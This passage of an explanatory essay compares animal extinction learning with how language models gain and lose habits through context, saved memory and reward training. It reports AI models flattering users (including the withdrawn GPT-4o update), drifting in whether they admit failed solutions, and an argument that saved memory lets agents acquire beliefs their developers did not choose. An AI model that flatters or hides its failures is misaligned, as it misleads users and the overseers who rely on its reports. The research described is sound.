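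Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time with two rounds of visible history and 20.6 percent with 80. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2 to 9.5 percent in a game about trusting the other player. In the other ten combinations, the models kept cooperating at least 95 percent of the time.

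A long history can be harmful even if defections are rare. Suppose two players each defect by accident in 1 percent of their moves. With two rounds visible, the record holds four moves, and the chance that at least one is a defection is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 percent. With 80 rounds visible, it holds 160 moves, and the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 80 percent. A player who retaliates whenever it sees a defection would therefore retaliate rarely with the short record and usually with the long one, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record.

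To test whether the history's length or its content was responsible, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in most of the five models they tested. Deleting the record of defections did not revive cooperation in the earlier experiment by Monoli and colleagues, but the opponent there was a program that kept defecting. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the opponent was another copy of the model, which could also start cooperating again.

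The models were told to maximize their long-term rewards and could see what the other players had done, so this decline is not pure drift. It also differs from extinction because it depended on how long old defections stayed visible. People may behave similarly. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and others in which very long memories reduced cooperation between human players.

The same history had a very different effect after the researchers changed a model's weights. They retrained Mistral-7B, a small model, on examples from the common-pot game in which the reasoning looked ahead to future rounds. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation in that game rose from 50.3 to 99.9 percent. It also rose in three games not used in the retraining, from 85.3 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8 to 100 in the trust game and from 16.6 to 95.9 in the fourth game. Since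 98 percent of the chosen examples ended in cooperation, the retraining may have taught the model cooperation more than foresight.

### How a saved-memory system works

The drift described so far should end with the conversation, unless saved memory carries part of it into the next one. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes Spark, a system that saves memory between conversations, in enough detail to trace a note through it. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark.

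1. When a conversation is over, the model reads it again together with feedback on the result, and writes a short rule of the form "when this situation occurs, do this". It adds a title and a question that a future search might ask.
2. Automatic checks reject malicious or worthless notes and merge a note that repeats an existing one.
3. The system stores the note on a server outside the model, where other models can read it too.
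4. In a later conversation, the model sends the server a search query. The server ranks its notes by relevance and by how useful they have been, and the best matches enter the context window.
5. The model can add to a note or rate it. Separate programs reconcile notes that conflict and combine related ones.
6. Those programs also delete notes that have decayed.

In the experiments with Spark, the model received notes only when it searched for them. Some other systems add notes automatically. In a comment on Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Gwern described how ChatGPT's memory appeared to work at the time. Users reported that the model either fully recalled something from another session or did not recall it at all, and that it drew on only a few sessions at once. Gwern took this as a sign that the system was retrieving text rather than adjusting its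 weights for each user, since adjusted weights would probably have produced vaguer traces of many sessions.

### A habit that returns when a note is missing

Suppose a model learned in training to write long answers, and 80 percent of its replies are long. On Monday, a user asks it to draft an email, gets five paragraphs and complains. The system saves a note: "When drafting emails, keep it short. The user rejects long answers."

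On Wednesday, the user asks for another email. The model searches for "email drafting preferences" and the note enters the context window, so the chance of a long answer is now 10 percent. On Friday, the user asks why a spreadsheet formula isn't working. The model searches for "spreadsheet formula error", and the server returns notes about spreadsheets. Nothing in the context window mentions length, so the chance of a long answer is 80 percent again. The following Monday, the user asks for another email, and the chance drops back to 10 percent.

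If the system retrieves the note in a share *r* of conversations, the overall rate of long answers is

*r* × 10% + (1 − *r*) × 80%

The overall rate is 38 percent when emails make up 60 percent of the user's requests. If the user switched to mostly spreadsheet questions and emails fell to 20 percent, the rate could rise to 66 percent without any change in the note or the weights.

Of the four kinds of relapse, this is closest to renewal. The model's habit is in its weights and affects every reply, much like the original memory in Bouton's account. The note is more like the extinction memory, because it affects only conversations in which a search retrieves it. The wording of the search query plays the role that the walls and smell of the chamber play in animal experiments.

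The match is incomplete. When Khoo and colleagues moved rats to a third chamber, the old response showed at most a weak return, whereas the model's habit comes back at full strength. The model also gets an explicit objection from the user, which a rat in extinction never does.

Deleting saved notes could produce something closer to spontaneous recovery. If the system removes any note that it has not used for 30 days, and the user writes no emails for a month, the long emails return on the user's next request simply because time has passed. This resembles the fading safety signal that Paskewitz and colleagues use to explain spontaneous recovery in animals.

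The developer could avoid both kinds of return by placing the note in every conversation. But then the user who wanted short emails might get a two-line answer to a legal question that needs a page.

### Agents that improved without new weights

Tablan and colleagues tested Spark on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. The agent, a model that can use tools, talked to a customer played by GPT-5.2 and had to find the right procedure among roughly 700 policy documents. It passed if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. Each agent went through all 97 tasks four times, finishing each round before starting the next.

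In one group of runs, the agent had no memory. In another, it learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded, and wrote notes based on that. In the third, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

| Model | Notes based on | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks passed at least once | Passed again on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | no notes | 6.4% | 13 | 61% |
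| Mistral Large | success or failure | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no notes | 24.8% | 40 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

The gains appeared between attempts, as one would expect if the notes were responsible. With corrections, Mistral passed 9 tasks in the first round, which it started with an empty store, and then 18, 16 and 23. Sonnet went from 26 to 48. Scores for the agents without memory stayed flat.

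The last column shows what Tablan and colleagues call the hold rate, which is how often an agent that passes a task passes it again on the next attempt. An agent without memory scores fairly high on this measure, because the tasks it passes tend to be easy ones. Mistral without notes passed again after 11 of its 18 passes (61 percent), and 9 of those 11 came from three tasks that it passed every time. The hold rate of 65 percent with corrections therefore looks no better than chance.

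The comparison puts the notes at a disadvantage, though, because corrections helped Mistral pass harder tasks. Tablan and colleagues' per-task results include 22 tasks that Mistral passed with corrections but never passed without memory. On those tasks, it passed again after 13 of 23 passes, or 57 percent. The notes seem to have helped, with the benefit lasting slightly more than half the time.

With corrections, Mistral failed on the next attempt after 15 of its 43 passes. In an animal, such a failure might suggest forgetting, but here the note could still be in the store. The agent may not have searched for it, or the server may have ranked it too low. The agent may also have read the note and ignored it, or followed a rule meant for a similar case. The simulated customer may have behaved differently. The hold rate counts only results, so it cannot distinguish these causes. The agent had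 at least one more attempt in 11 of the 15 cases, and it passed the task again in 6 of those 11. That could mean the note was there all along, but the agent also received a new correction after each failure, so it may have used a newer note.

Mistral's hold rate was much higher, 88 percent, in the runs where it learned only whether it had succeeded or failed. Of the 16 tasks it passed in those runs, it could also pass 11 without memory, so part of the difference comes from easier tasks. Each condition ran only once, and the 95 percent intervals are wide. Sonnet did 13 percentage points better with corrections than with no memory, with an interval from 1 to 26.

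This experiment does not test extinction, because the right answer to a task never changed. Under Spark's instructions, the model must not contradict or weaken any note marked as a verified rule, and must save a separate note about the conflict. If the bank changed a policy, the old rule could therefore stay in the store beside a newer note that contradicted it, at least until another program reconciled the two. Behavior would then depend on which note the search returned, much like Bouton's two competing memories.

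### Adapting to feedback without being told

A note can only help if the model acts on it. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their behavior after bad results without being told to. In one part, a cue came before a bad outcome in four exchanges. For example, a tool failed whenever a request contained a certain keyword. The cue appeared again after two unrelated exchanges, and only the model's first response counted.

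The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-R1, responded appropriately in 69.7 percent of these cases, and the worst, Qwen-2.5-7B, in 35.7 percent. The whole exchange was only about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), so the models could easily process all of it at once. Five PhD students in computer science got everything right.

Models scored an average of 75.0 percent when they had to adopt a preference, but only 17.6 percent when they had to stop doing something. They usually learned to use a particular directory for files, but avoided technical jargon in only 4 percent of cases after a user had shown confusion. In one type of item, which closely resembles the example of the long emails, the user shows impatience and the model is supposed to shorten its answers.

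The gap fits the earlier finding that models learn less from failure than from success, but it may also reflect the difficulty of the tasks. Choosing a directory is a single decision, while avoiding jargon requires care with every sentence, and another language model judged whether the response was good enough. If the gap is real, it matters for extinction, which requires a learner to stop doing something.

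Adding a memory system helped only a little. Qin and colleagues compared three memory-equipped agents with the models they were built on. Two scored 2.3 and 3.9 points higher overall, and the third scored 2.1 points lower. In another test, the researchers themselves saved exactly the information the model needed, such as the cue and the bad outcome that followed it. DeepSeek-R1 improved mainly on a different part of the benchmark, which measures whether a theme in an earlier text influences later creative writing, so having the right information saved does not guarantee that a model will use it to avoid a mistake.

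### Does memory make the system a learner again?

Herd, who writes about AI safety, argues that memory will change how AI agents behave in ways their developers did not choose. An agent that works on long tasks needs to remember its solutions, and the same mechanism lets it store new beliefs and habits. He gives the example of an agent that concludes that some AI systems count as people and saves that conclusion. Its training to be helpful and honest toward people would then apply to those systems too, even though its weights had not changed. He also argues that developers will struggle to block such memories without blocking useful ones.

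When Herd wrote this in April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory. Spark comes close because its model decides what to search for and writes its own notes, although the developers prescribe the form of the notes and supply the feedback.

Against this, one can say that the weights still determine how the system uses any memory. Herd partly accepts the point. In reply to a comment, he writes that learning agents "still have an LLM at their heart", so the training of that model remains important. The argument is easier to see if the fixed-function formula includes the store of notes, *M*:

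reply: P(y | x, notes retrieved from M, θ, s)

new M = update(old M, latest conversation; θ)

The store changes from one conversation to the next, but the weights θ do not. θ appears in both lines because the same frozen model reads and writes the notes. (In Spark, separate programs also edit the store.) A model that rarely stops doing something after a failure may write a poor note about the failure, and may also fail to follow a good one.

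Several results support this reply. Sonnet passed 48 of 97 tasks (49 percent) in its last round, after it had built up its notes. Mistral, a weaker model, succeeded in 28.9 percent of its attempts when it read Sonnet's finished store, which held much the same notes. The retrained Mistral-7B that kept cooperating after 80 rounds of history is further support.

But the same weights can produce a wide range of behavior. Mistral's success rate was 6.4 percent without notes and more than four times that with Sonnet's notes, though its weights did not change. Sonnet also improved when it read Mistral's notes, from 24.8 to 31.4 percent. A developer who tests a model without its memory would therefore learn little about what the whole system will do after a month of use.

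Both sides can be right, because Herd is describing the system and the reply is about the model inside it. The system can meet all three conditions for extinction. A note can record that a behavior is no longer rewarded, the saved memory changes, and the change lasts beyond the session. A developer can also read the system's memories, delete one of them or copy them all into another system, which no experimenter can do with a rat.

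Herd also counts fine-tuning, in which a developer trains new information into the model, as a form of memory. The reply doesn't hold for fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

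## Does unrewarded behavior fade when training resumes?

Once a developer resumes training, the weights change again, so the fixed-function argument no longer applies. A model in training resembles a rat more closely than a frozen model does, because it tries responses, receives scores and changes lastingly as a result. Even so, the usual training methods do little to make a behavior fade merely because its reward has stopped.

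### The policy-gradient update

Developers who train language models with reward mostly use policy-gradient methods. "Policy" is the technical word for the probabilities with which a model gives each possible response. If the model gives response *y* with probability P(y), and a program scores it R(y), the average reward is

J = Σ P(y) R(y)

Training tries to raise J by moving each weight in the direction that increases it. Writing ∇ for the slope with respect to the weights, and using the fact that ∇P(y) equals P(y) ∇log P(y), the direction is

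∇J = Σ P(y) R(y) ∇log P(y)

Because each term contains P(y), the program doesn't have to go through every possible response. It can sample a few from the model and average over those. For each sampled response, it makes the change

change in weights = η × (R(y) − b) × ∇log P(y)

Here η is the learning rate and *b* is a baseline, usually the average reward of comparable responses. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those below it become less likely. The baseline reduces noise without shifting the average update. Its contribution to that average is b × Σ P(y) ∇log P(y), which equals b × ∇ΣP(y). This is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

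The term in brackets, the policy-gradient error, changes how likely one response is compared with the others. It looks like the error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but that error changes how much reward the learner expects, and a rat that expects less food runs less.

### Two responses and no reward

Suppose a model flatters the user in 90 percent of its replies to a prompt and replies plainly in the other 10 percent. A single adjustable number, *z*, sets these rates through P(flattering) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), so *z* is about 2.2. The slope of log P with respect to *z* is 0.1 for a flattering reply and −0.9 for a plain one.

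Now the reward stops, and every reply scores zero. If the baseline is also zero, every update is zero. If the baseline is still 1, left over from the time when flattery earned a point, every reply is a disappointment:

- A flattering reply changes *z* by η × (0 − 1) × 0.1, or −0.1η. This happens 90 percent of the time.
- A plain reply changes *z* by η × (0 − 1) × (−0.9), or +0.9η. This happens 10 percent of the time.

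The average is 0.9 × (−0.1η) + 0.1 × 0.9η, which is zero. The program penalizes flattery often and slightly, and plain replies rarely and heavily, and the two cancel. In general, the expected change is

η × P(flattering) × P(plain) × (R for flattering − R for plain)

The baseline cancels out, so only the difference between the two rewards matters. Giving both replies zero reward has the same average effect as giving each one point.

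Common training methods go further and make no update at all in this situation. GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. As *NGRPO* (2025) points out, if every response in a group gets the same score, each has an advantage (its score relative to the baseline) of zero. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, found identical scores in 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75 percent). According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the size of a GRPO update depends on how much the scores in a group differ.

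*DAPO* (2025) describes a training variant that discards every prompt on which all responses succeed or all fail, and samples new prompts until the batch is full. If every response to a prompt fails, then, none of them are used in training. In animals, such unrewarded attempts produce extinction.

### What does make the habit fall

For flattery to decline, something has to make a plain reply better by comparison. A plain reply may earn more, or flattery may carry a cost, such as a deduction for long answers. The developer can also add a penalty that pulls the model toward a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself, or toward randomness. With a penalty of strength β, the expected change in *z* becomes

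η × P(flattering) × P(plain) × [reward difference − β × (z − z of the reference)]

A bonus for randomness works like a reference that gives both replies equally often. The table uses η = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Situation | First expected change in *z* | Where flattery is heading from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reply earns anything | 0 | no systematic change |
| Both replies earn 1 | 0 | no systematic change |
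| A plain reply earns 1 | −0.090 | toward 0% |
| Flattery costs 0.2 | −0.018 | toward 0% |
| No reward, pull toward a reference that flatters 30% of the time | −0.027 | toward 30% |
| No reward, bonus for randomness | −0.020 | toward 50% |

The pull toward a reference model comes closest to the usual idea of extinction. Reward holds flattery above the reference model's level, and when the reward stops, flattery falls back. But if the developer uses the flattering model itself as the reference, the pull won't reduce flattery.

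The decline also differs in shape from the Rescorla-Wagner example, where the first unrewarded trial removed the most strength. A strong habit barely weakens at first, because the product P(flattering) × P(plain) is small when one reply dominates. If a plain reply gets a reward of 1 and flattery gets 0, lowering the probability of flattery from 99 to 50 percent takes about eight times as many updates as lowering it from 90 to 50 percent.

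The program can reward a plain reply only if the model produces one. In a group of eight replies, the chance that all eight flatter is 43 percent for a model that flatters 90 percent of the time, and 92 percent for one that flatters 99 percent of the time. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by rewarding models for producing an exact movie quotation. A model that initially produced it 3.5 percent of the time learned to do so almost always, after a plateau of about 40 training steps. One that started at 0.5 percent reached only 10 percent, and models that started at zero stayed there.

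In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), researchers distorted how simple artificial agents learned, then removed the distortion and continued training. Behaviors resembling addiction and compulsion faded, but avoidance persisted unless the researchers forced the agents onto the route they had been avoiding. An agent that avoids a route gets no new experience to correct what it learned about it, just as a person who avoids the cellar never finds out that it is safe.

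Pressing a lever takes effort, and a rat could be grooming, exploring or sleeping instead. Once the food stops, pressing is worse than these alternatives, so the rat presses less. A language model uses about as much computation to write a flattering sentence as a plain one of the same length, and it has nothing else to do. Experimenters rarely have to mention effort and competing activities because every animal faces them, but a developer has to write them into the reward.

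### When the reward is random

In practice, rewards often continue but stop depending on what the model does, for instance because the scoring program is broken. The model's behavior does change in real training runs, sometimes a lot, although the formula still predicts no average change because random scores have the same average for every reply.

In the best-known example, summarized in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model with random rewards raised its score on 500 math problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Two other model families improved little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had seen many of the problems before.

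Another explanation is clipping, which most of these methods include. Once a word's probability has risen by a set proportion in one round, often 20 percent, clipping stops rewarding further increases. A word at 50 percent can then rise to 60, but a word at 1 percent can rise only to 1.2. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes and questions the argument that this favors whatever the model already tends to do. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) proved that with random rewards, the ordinary part of the update has no average effect on how varied the model's output is. Under the conditions they set out, however, the limit on increases makes the output less varied, and the matching limit on decreases makes it more varied.

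Whether random rewards help or hurt also depends on the model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same model, saved at different points in its original training, on the same responses with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the earlier version gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one 4.5. The later version's best run went from 13.5 to 80 percent correct. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards on 100 math prompts lowered the score of another model, OLMo 3, on a set of school math problems from 86 to about 32 percent, but barely changed its general knowledge or its ability to follow instructions. With 10,000 varied prompts, all three abilities collapsed.

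Trained behavior can therefore weaken in retraining without extinction. OLMo 3 was still rewarded for correct math answers, but it was rewarded just as much for wrong ones, and the updates changed the model until it lost the skill.

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' scores mostly rose during a period of training "without rewards". One model's average over six math tests went from 9.4 to 22.3 percent. The title refers to experiments in which rats learned the layout of a maze without food. But the researchers gave every response an advantage of 1, which reinforces responses regardless of quality, and added clipping and a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They also reported each model's best average score, which overstates the improvement when scores rise and fall during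 training. The experiment shows that models can change without informative reward, but it doesn't test what happens to a behavior after its reward stops.

### Copies that received another copy's rewards

The clearest demonstration of a drawback is *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026), which adapted a classic experiment on dogs. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs the same electric shocks. One dog could end each shock by pressing a panel, while its partner's panel did nothing. Psychologists call the partner "yoked" because its outcomes depend on another animal's actions. Most yoked dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping a barrier.

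Schulz used copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in a game where the model answers A or B twice. He first trained the model to answer B, then A. He then made pairs of identical copies and trained them for 64 updates of eight games each:

- One copy had control. It earned a point 90 percent of the time after answering B then A, and 10 percent of the time after anything else.
- Its yoked twin received the same points in the same order, whatever it answered.
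- Both paid 0.2 points whenever their first answer was B, to stand for the effort of pressing the panel.

Schulz included the cost because without it, a yoked copy's answers would have had no consequences, so the copies could not have shown anything like the dogs' tendency to press less. This is another form of the two-response calculation, since the points favored no answer on average for the yoked copy and the cost was the only systematic difference between answers.

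Across eight pairs, the copies with control answered B then A in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while the yoked copies did so in only 634. The yoked copies answered A twice, which avoids the cost, in 2,369 games, compared with 23 for the copies with control. The trained habit had largely disappeared in the yoked copies, even though they still received points about 90 percent of the time. This resembles extinction because the habit no longer affected the reward, but Schulz had taught the habit with examples rather than reward, and the points never stopped.

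Schulz then tested how quickly each copy learned a new version of the game with different answer words. The prompt contained no history, so only the changed weights could affect the results. He measured each copy's average score over the next 32 updates and subtracted its starting score. The copies with control gained 4.02 percentage points more than their twins, and the difference was positive in all eight pairs. The advantage was only in speed, since both groups performed equally well after 16 updates. On two of the four answer sequences, the copies with control started behind their twins and overtook them within four updates.

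The copies with control did better than the yoked copies mostly because control helped them, not because uncontrollable reward damaged the yoked copies as the shocks seemed to damage the dogs. Schulz checked this with reference copies that had no reward learning. The yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies, if anything slightly faster, and the copies with control were 3.81 points ahead of the reference copies.

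The two groups had also practiced different answers, which could explain much of the benefit. Extra copies trained on their controlling twins' answers, without the game-by-game points, gained nearly as much (3.35 points over the reference copies).

The second experiment removed that difference. Schulz wrote the answers in advance, so both copies in a pair trained on the same answers in the same order. In every update, two of the eight games earned a point. For one copy these were the two games with the answer B then A, and for the other they were chosen regardless of the answer. There was no cost. The new task required a sequence of three answers, each with three options, and the training showed the correct sequence directly. Over the first eight updates, copies whose points had depended on the answers were ahead by 8.67 percentage points, and they led in all 16 pairs.

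This evidence comes from small models and button games, and Schulz trained only part of the weights. If the result holds more widely, the way a developer rewarded a model in the past affects how quickly later training can change it, even when its current answers don't show this.

### Admitting failure when only success pays

A model may also have a useful habit that the reward ignores. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied whether a model admits that its solution failed. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target.

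Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, admitted 67.7 percent of its failures on a set of test problems after training on 865 correct solutions and 135 honest failure reports. It then went through 300 steps of GRPO that rewarded only correct solutions, and this stage was repeated 20 times from the same starting model.

If unrewarded behavior faded as it does in animals, admissions should have declined in most runs. Instead, ten runs ended above the starting level and ten below it. The final admission rate averaged 62.8 percent, a drop of 4.9 points, which is only slightly more than one standard error and could easily be chance. But individual runs ended anywhere between 25.7 and 90.3 percent, while the share of problems they solved stayed between 34 and 49 percent.

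This is roughly what the two-response calculation predicts. Training doesn't systematically strengthen or weaken the habit, and random updates push each run in its own direction. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how training can narrow a model to a few strategies, shows that the sampling noise in GRPO updates averages to zero, as in the calculation. In a single run, the random pushes can still add up. Updates become small when the habit appears close to 0 or 100 percent of the time, so a run that drifts that far tends to stay there.

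Feng and colleagues found that very small differences in training can lead to very different admission rates. Changing only how the computer split up the arithmetic, which altered rounding errors, produced rates from 18.6 to 84.8 percent. In another test, they saved a model halfway through training and continued it ten times with different random draws. The ten copies ended with rates from 11.2 to 88.0 percent, although this was the widest spread among eight such tests.

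The calculation is imperfect because the reward affected the admissions indirectly. GRPO scores a whole response, so when a group contains some correct solutions, a failed attempt scores below average and every word in it becomes less likely, including an honest admission. A silent failure gets the same penalty, so the two penalties would cancel in the simple calculation, but they may not in a network that uses the same weights for many purposes. In a pilot test with three pairs of runs, exempting the admission from the penalty raised the admission rate by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger tests did not show that this exemption made the runs reliably more alike.

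Results were similar for a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question." When the examples included it with no rule about when to use it, its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90 percent. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

Feng and colleagues made admissions more consistent by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting probabilities on failed attempts. The penalty cut the standard deviation between runs from 18.9 to 8.9 points, but the model solved fewer problems. In a model with about five times as many weights, the penalty narrowed the spread by about two-thirds, and the model solved slightly more problems.

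Smaller tests with the Gemma and Phi models did not show this wide variation. The researchers also trained the habit with examples, so no reward was withdrawn. The result is best described as drift, which may be harder for developers to handle than steady extinction because they can learn little from one training run about the next.

### Extinction and forgetting by interference

Training can also weaken a behavior that never comes up during training. The same weights support many skills, so changes that improve one can damage another. Researchers call this interference, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe.

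*Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks* (2026) describes a small network that had mastered four skills and was then rewarded only for correct responses. When the researchers concentrated training on one skill, the other three weakened. Training only those three brought them back to 99.83 percent accuracy, but the first skill dropped to 89.06 percent.

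The network in this experiment had no practice at the skill while its weights changed for other reasons. In extinction, by contrast, a rat presses the lever and gets no food. Time away from the lever does not extinguish the rat's habit, but a network can lose a skill it doesn't practice if it trains on something else.

Training programs can also shrink all the weights slightly at regular intervals, which erodes whatever the model doesn't practice. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) simulates 10,000 separate memories that lose 1.5 percent of their strength every 32 updates. At that rate, an unpracticed memory loses half its strength in about 1,470 updates. Only frequent patterns survive. The paper uses "reinforcement" to mean repeated exposure, with no reward involved.

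If a model flatters less after retraining, the cause could be interference from other training, the missing reward for flattery, or a higher reward for plain replies. A developer could separate these causes by training three copies of the model. The first would train on other tasks, without the prompts that produce flattery, so any decline would come from interference. The second would also train on those prompts, with flattering and plain replies scoring equally. The third would train on them with plain replies scoring higher. If flattery fell only in the third copy, the cause would be the higher score for plain replies, not the missing reward.

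### Does sparse reward make a trained behavior last longer?

Animals rewarded only some of the time keep responding longer after reward stops than those rewarded every time. In the policy-gradient formula, how a behavior changes depends only on the current weights and rewards, so if two training schedules produced identical weights, the behavior would fade at the same rate after both, however often it had been rewarded.

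If training also pulls *z* toward a reference, sparse reward would even make the habit fade sooner. Reward holds *z* above the reference by the average reward difference divided by β, so a habit rewarded every time settles at a higher level than one rewarded a quarter of the time, and takes longer to drop to any given point. The simple Rescorla-Wagner rule makes the same prediction about animals, where it is wrong.

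Schulz's results suggest one way persistence could still arise. Two models can give similar answers yet learn at different speeds because their earlier rewards depended on their answers to different degrees. He hypothesizes that the looser the link between reward and response, the more slowly the model learns afterward. If so, a habit trained with unreliable reward might take longer to remove because the model would learn everything more slowly. This would resemble the partial reinforcement extinction effect but would not require learning to tolerate disappointment. Schulz has tested only the two extremes of the link and has not tested removing a habit.

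There appears to be no direct test of this effect in language models. Clay and colleagues compare "sparse" and "dense" reward, but they use "sparse" to mean reward only for a complete correct answer and "dense" to mean partial credit along the way. On one hard math problem, a model that started at about 4 percent correct reached 10 percent with sparse reward and 92 percent with dense reward. This measures how well models learn a behavior, not how long it lasts.

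*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring persistence. Researchers replaced an agent's task with a different one and checked whether it kept taking the actions that suited the old task. Reward training made agents do this more often in all three test environments. But the researchers did not vary how often the agents earned reward, and the test measured frozen agents' failure to respond to new instructions.

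A direct test would reward some copies of a model for every flattering reply and others for one in four, until both groups flattered 90 percent of the time. The developer would then reward plain replies slightly more than flattering ones in both groups and count the updates until flattery fell to 50 percent. Without that difference in reward, training would not push either group to change.

### Products that learn from their users

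Two companies have described in some detail how their users' reactions entered the retraining of their models.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said that May that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that these ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

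In the formula, the reward difference had shifted in favor of flattery. The episode suggests that keeping flattery rare had depended on a reward that continued to discourage it. OpenAI did not have to wait for the new habit to fade because it could restore the previous version, a remedy that has no counterpart in animals.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described a faster cycle in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Cursor releases a version, records the reactions, trains the model on them with a policy-gradient method and releases the next version, with each round taking about two hours. To explain the method, the company used a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

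0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does better by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25 percent. Cursor reported that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

This is probably the closest thing to extinction among deployed products. If programmers stopped accepting a certain kind of suggestion, it would score −0.25 each time, against 0 for silence, and the model would gradually stop making it. The change would be in the weights, so it would last beyond the session and apply to every user. But the suggestions would fade because Cursor penalizes rejected ones and lets the model stay silent instead. If a rejected suggestion scored 0, like silence, training would on average push the model neither toward nor away from a kind of suggestion that nobody accepted any more.

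### Weights that change during use

In both products, the weights are still frozen between releases. In some research designs, certain weights change during use. In the test-time training layers that Yu Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, part of the model is a small network that takes a training step on each piece of text as the model reads it. The step uses an error-correcting rule similar to the one that made responses fade in Qiao's DeltaNet networks.

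The small network learns to reconstruct the text and receives no reward score, so a missing reward could affect it only if the text recorded the outcomes, as with an ordinary context window. Its weights also reset to the same starting values for each new text, so nothing it learns in one conversation carries over to the next. By the standard used for animals, a decline in such a model's unrewarded behavior would be no more lasting than one produced by in-context learning.

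A design that carried the changed weights over to the next conversation would meet that standard. But the user's other conversations would also change the weights, and a month of unrelated ones could make a habit disappear through interference, even if no reward was withheld.

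## Does behavior removed by retraining return?

Suppose a developer retrains the flattering model until it praises the user in 2 percent of replies instead of 30, then freezes the new weights and releases them. The retraining may have erased the habit, leaving weights much like those of a model that never flattered, or it may have left most of the habit in place and added something that holds it back, as in Bouton's account of extinction. The developer's tests would show 2 percent in both cases, and the difference would appear only when someone retrained the model again or used it in a setting unlike the one it was retrained in.

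Most experiments on this question involve facts and skills, and only a few involve a reward that stopped.

### A skill that vanished in 150 steps

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, built a test in which they controlled everything the model learned. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained a new network on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions about the same people, such as when someone was born, which it learned to answer with almost 100 percent accuracy. Finally, they trained it on questions and answers about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

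Within 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell to about 10 percent. The network had learned to answer them in a stage of 62,500 steps. To see whether the facts were gone, the researchers copied the network at many points, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so retraining on one could not teach the answers to the other. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 percent, and a copy from the end of the stage scored 96 percent.

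Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They think the network kept the facts but lost task alignment, their term for the ability to apply those facts to a certain kind of question. If anything, their scoring understates the effect, because they required recovered answers to match exactly but measured the drop in accuracy using only the first piece of each answer.

Without retraining on old questions, however, accuracy rose only from about 10 to about 20 percent by the end of the stage. Retraining on half of the old questions is also a good deal of practice. The experiment shows that a behavior can disappear from the output while the weights still hold what is needed to restore it, but it does not show that the behavior will return.

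### Where the change lies

Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which training moved the weights at different stages. The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights in much the same space as learning the old questions had, which suggests that those steps mainly undid the earlier learning. The later steps moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, especially in the model's bottom layers, which process the text first.

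The researchers use a simplified network to show why a perpendicular change need not destroy anything. Suppose a layer with weights W turns an input X into the output Y = WX, and training adds a change ΔW. The output then shifts by ΔW X. If the change is perpendicular to the old weights, in the sense that WᵀΔW = 0, the overlap between the old output and the shift is

Yᵀ(ΔW X) = XᵀWᵀΔW X = 0

The old output remains intact, with something added in a direction it did not use. The layers above may process the shifted signal incorrectly, but a little retraining can correct that. The proof covers a stack of purely linear layers with small weights, so it illustrates the idea but does not establish it for a real language model.

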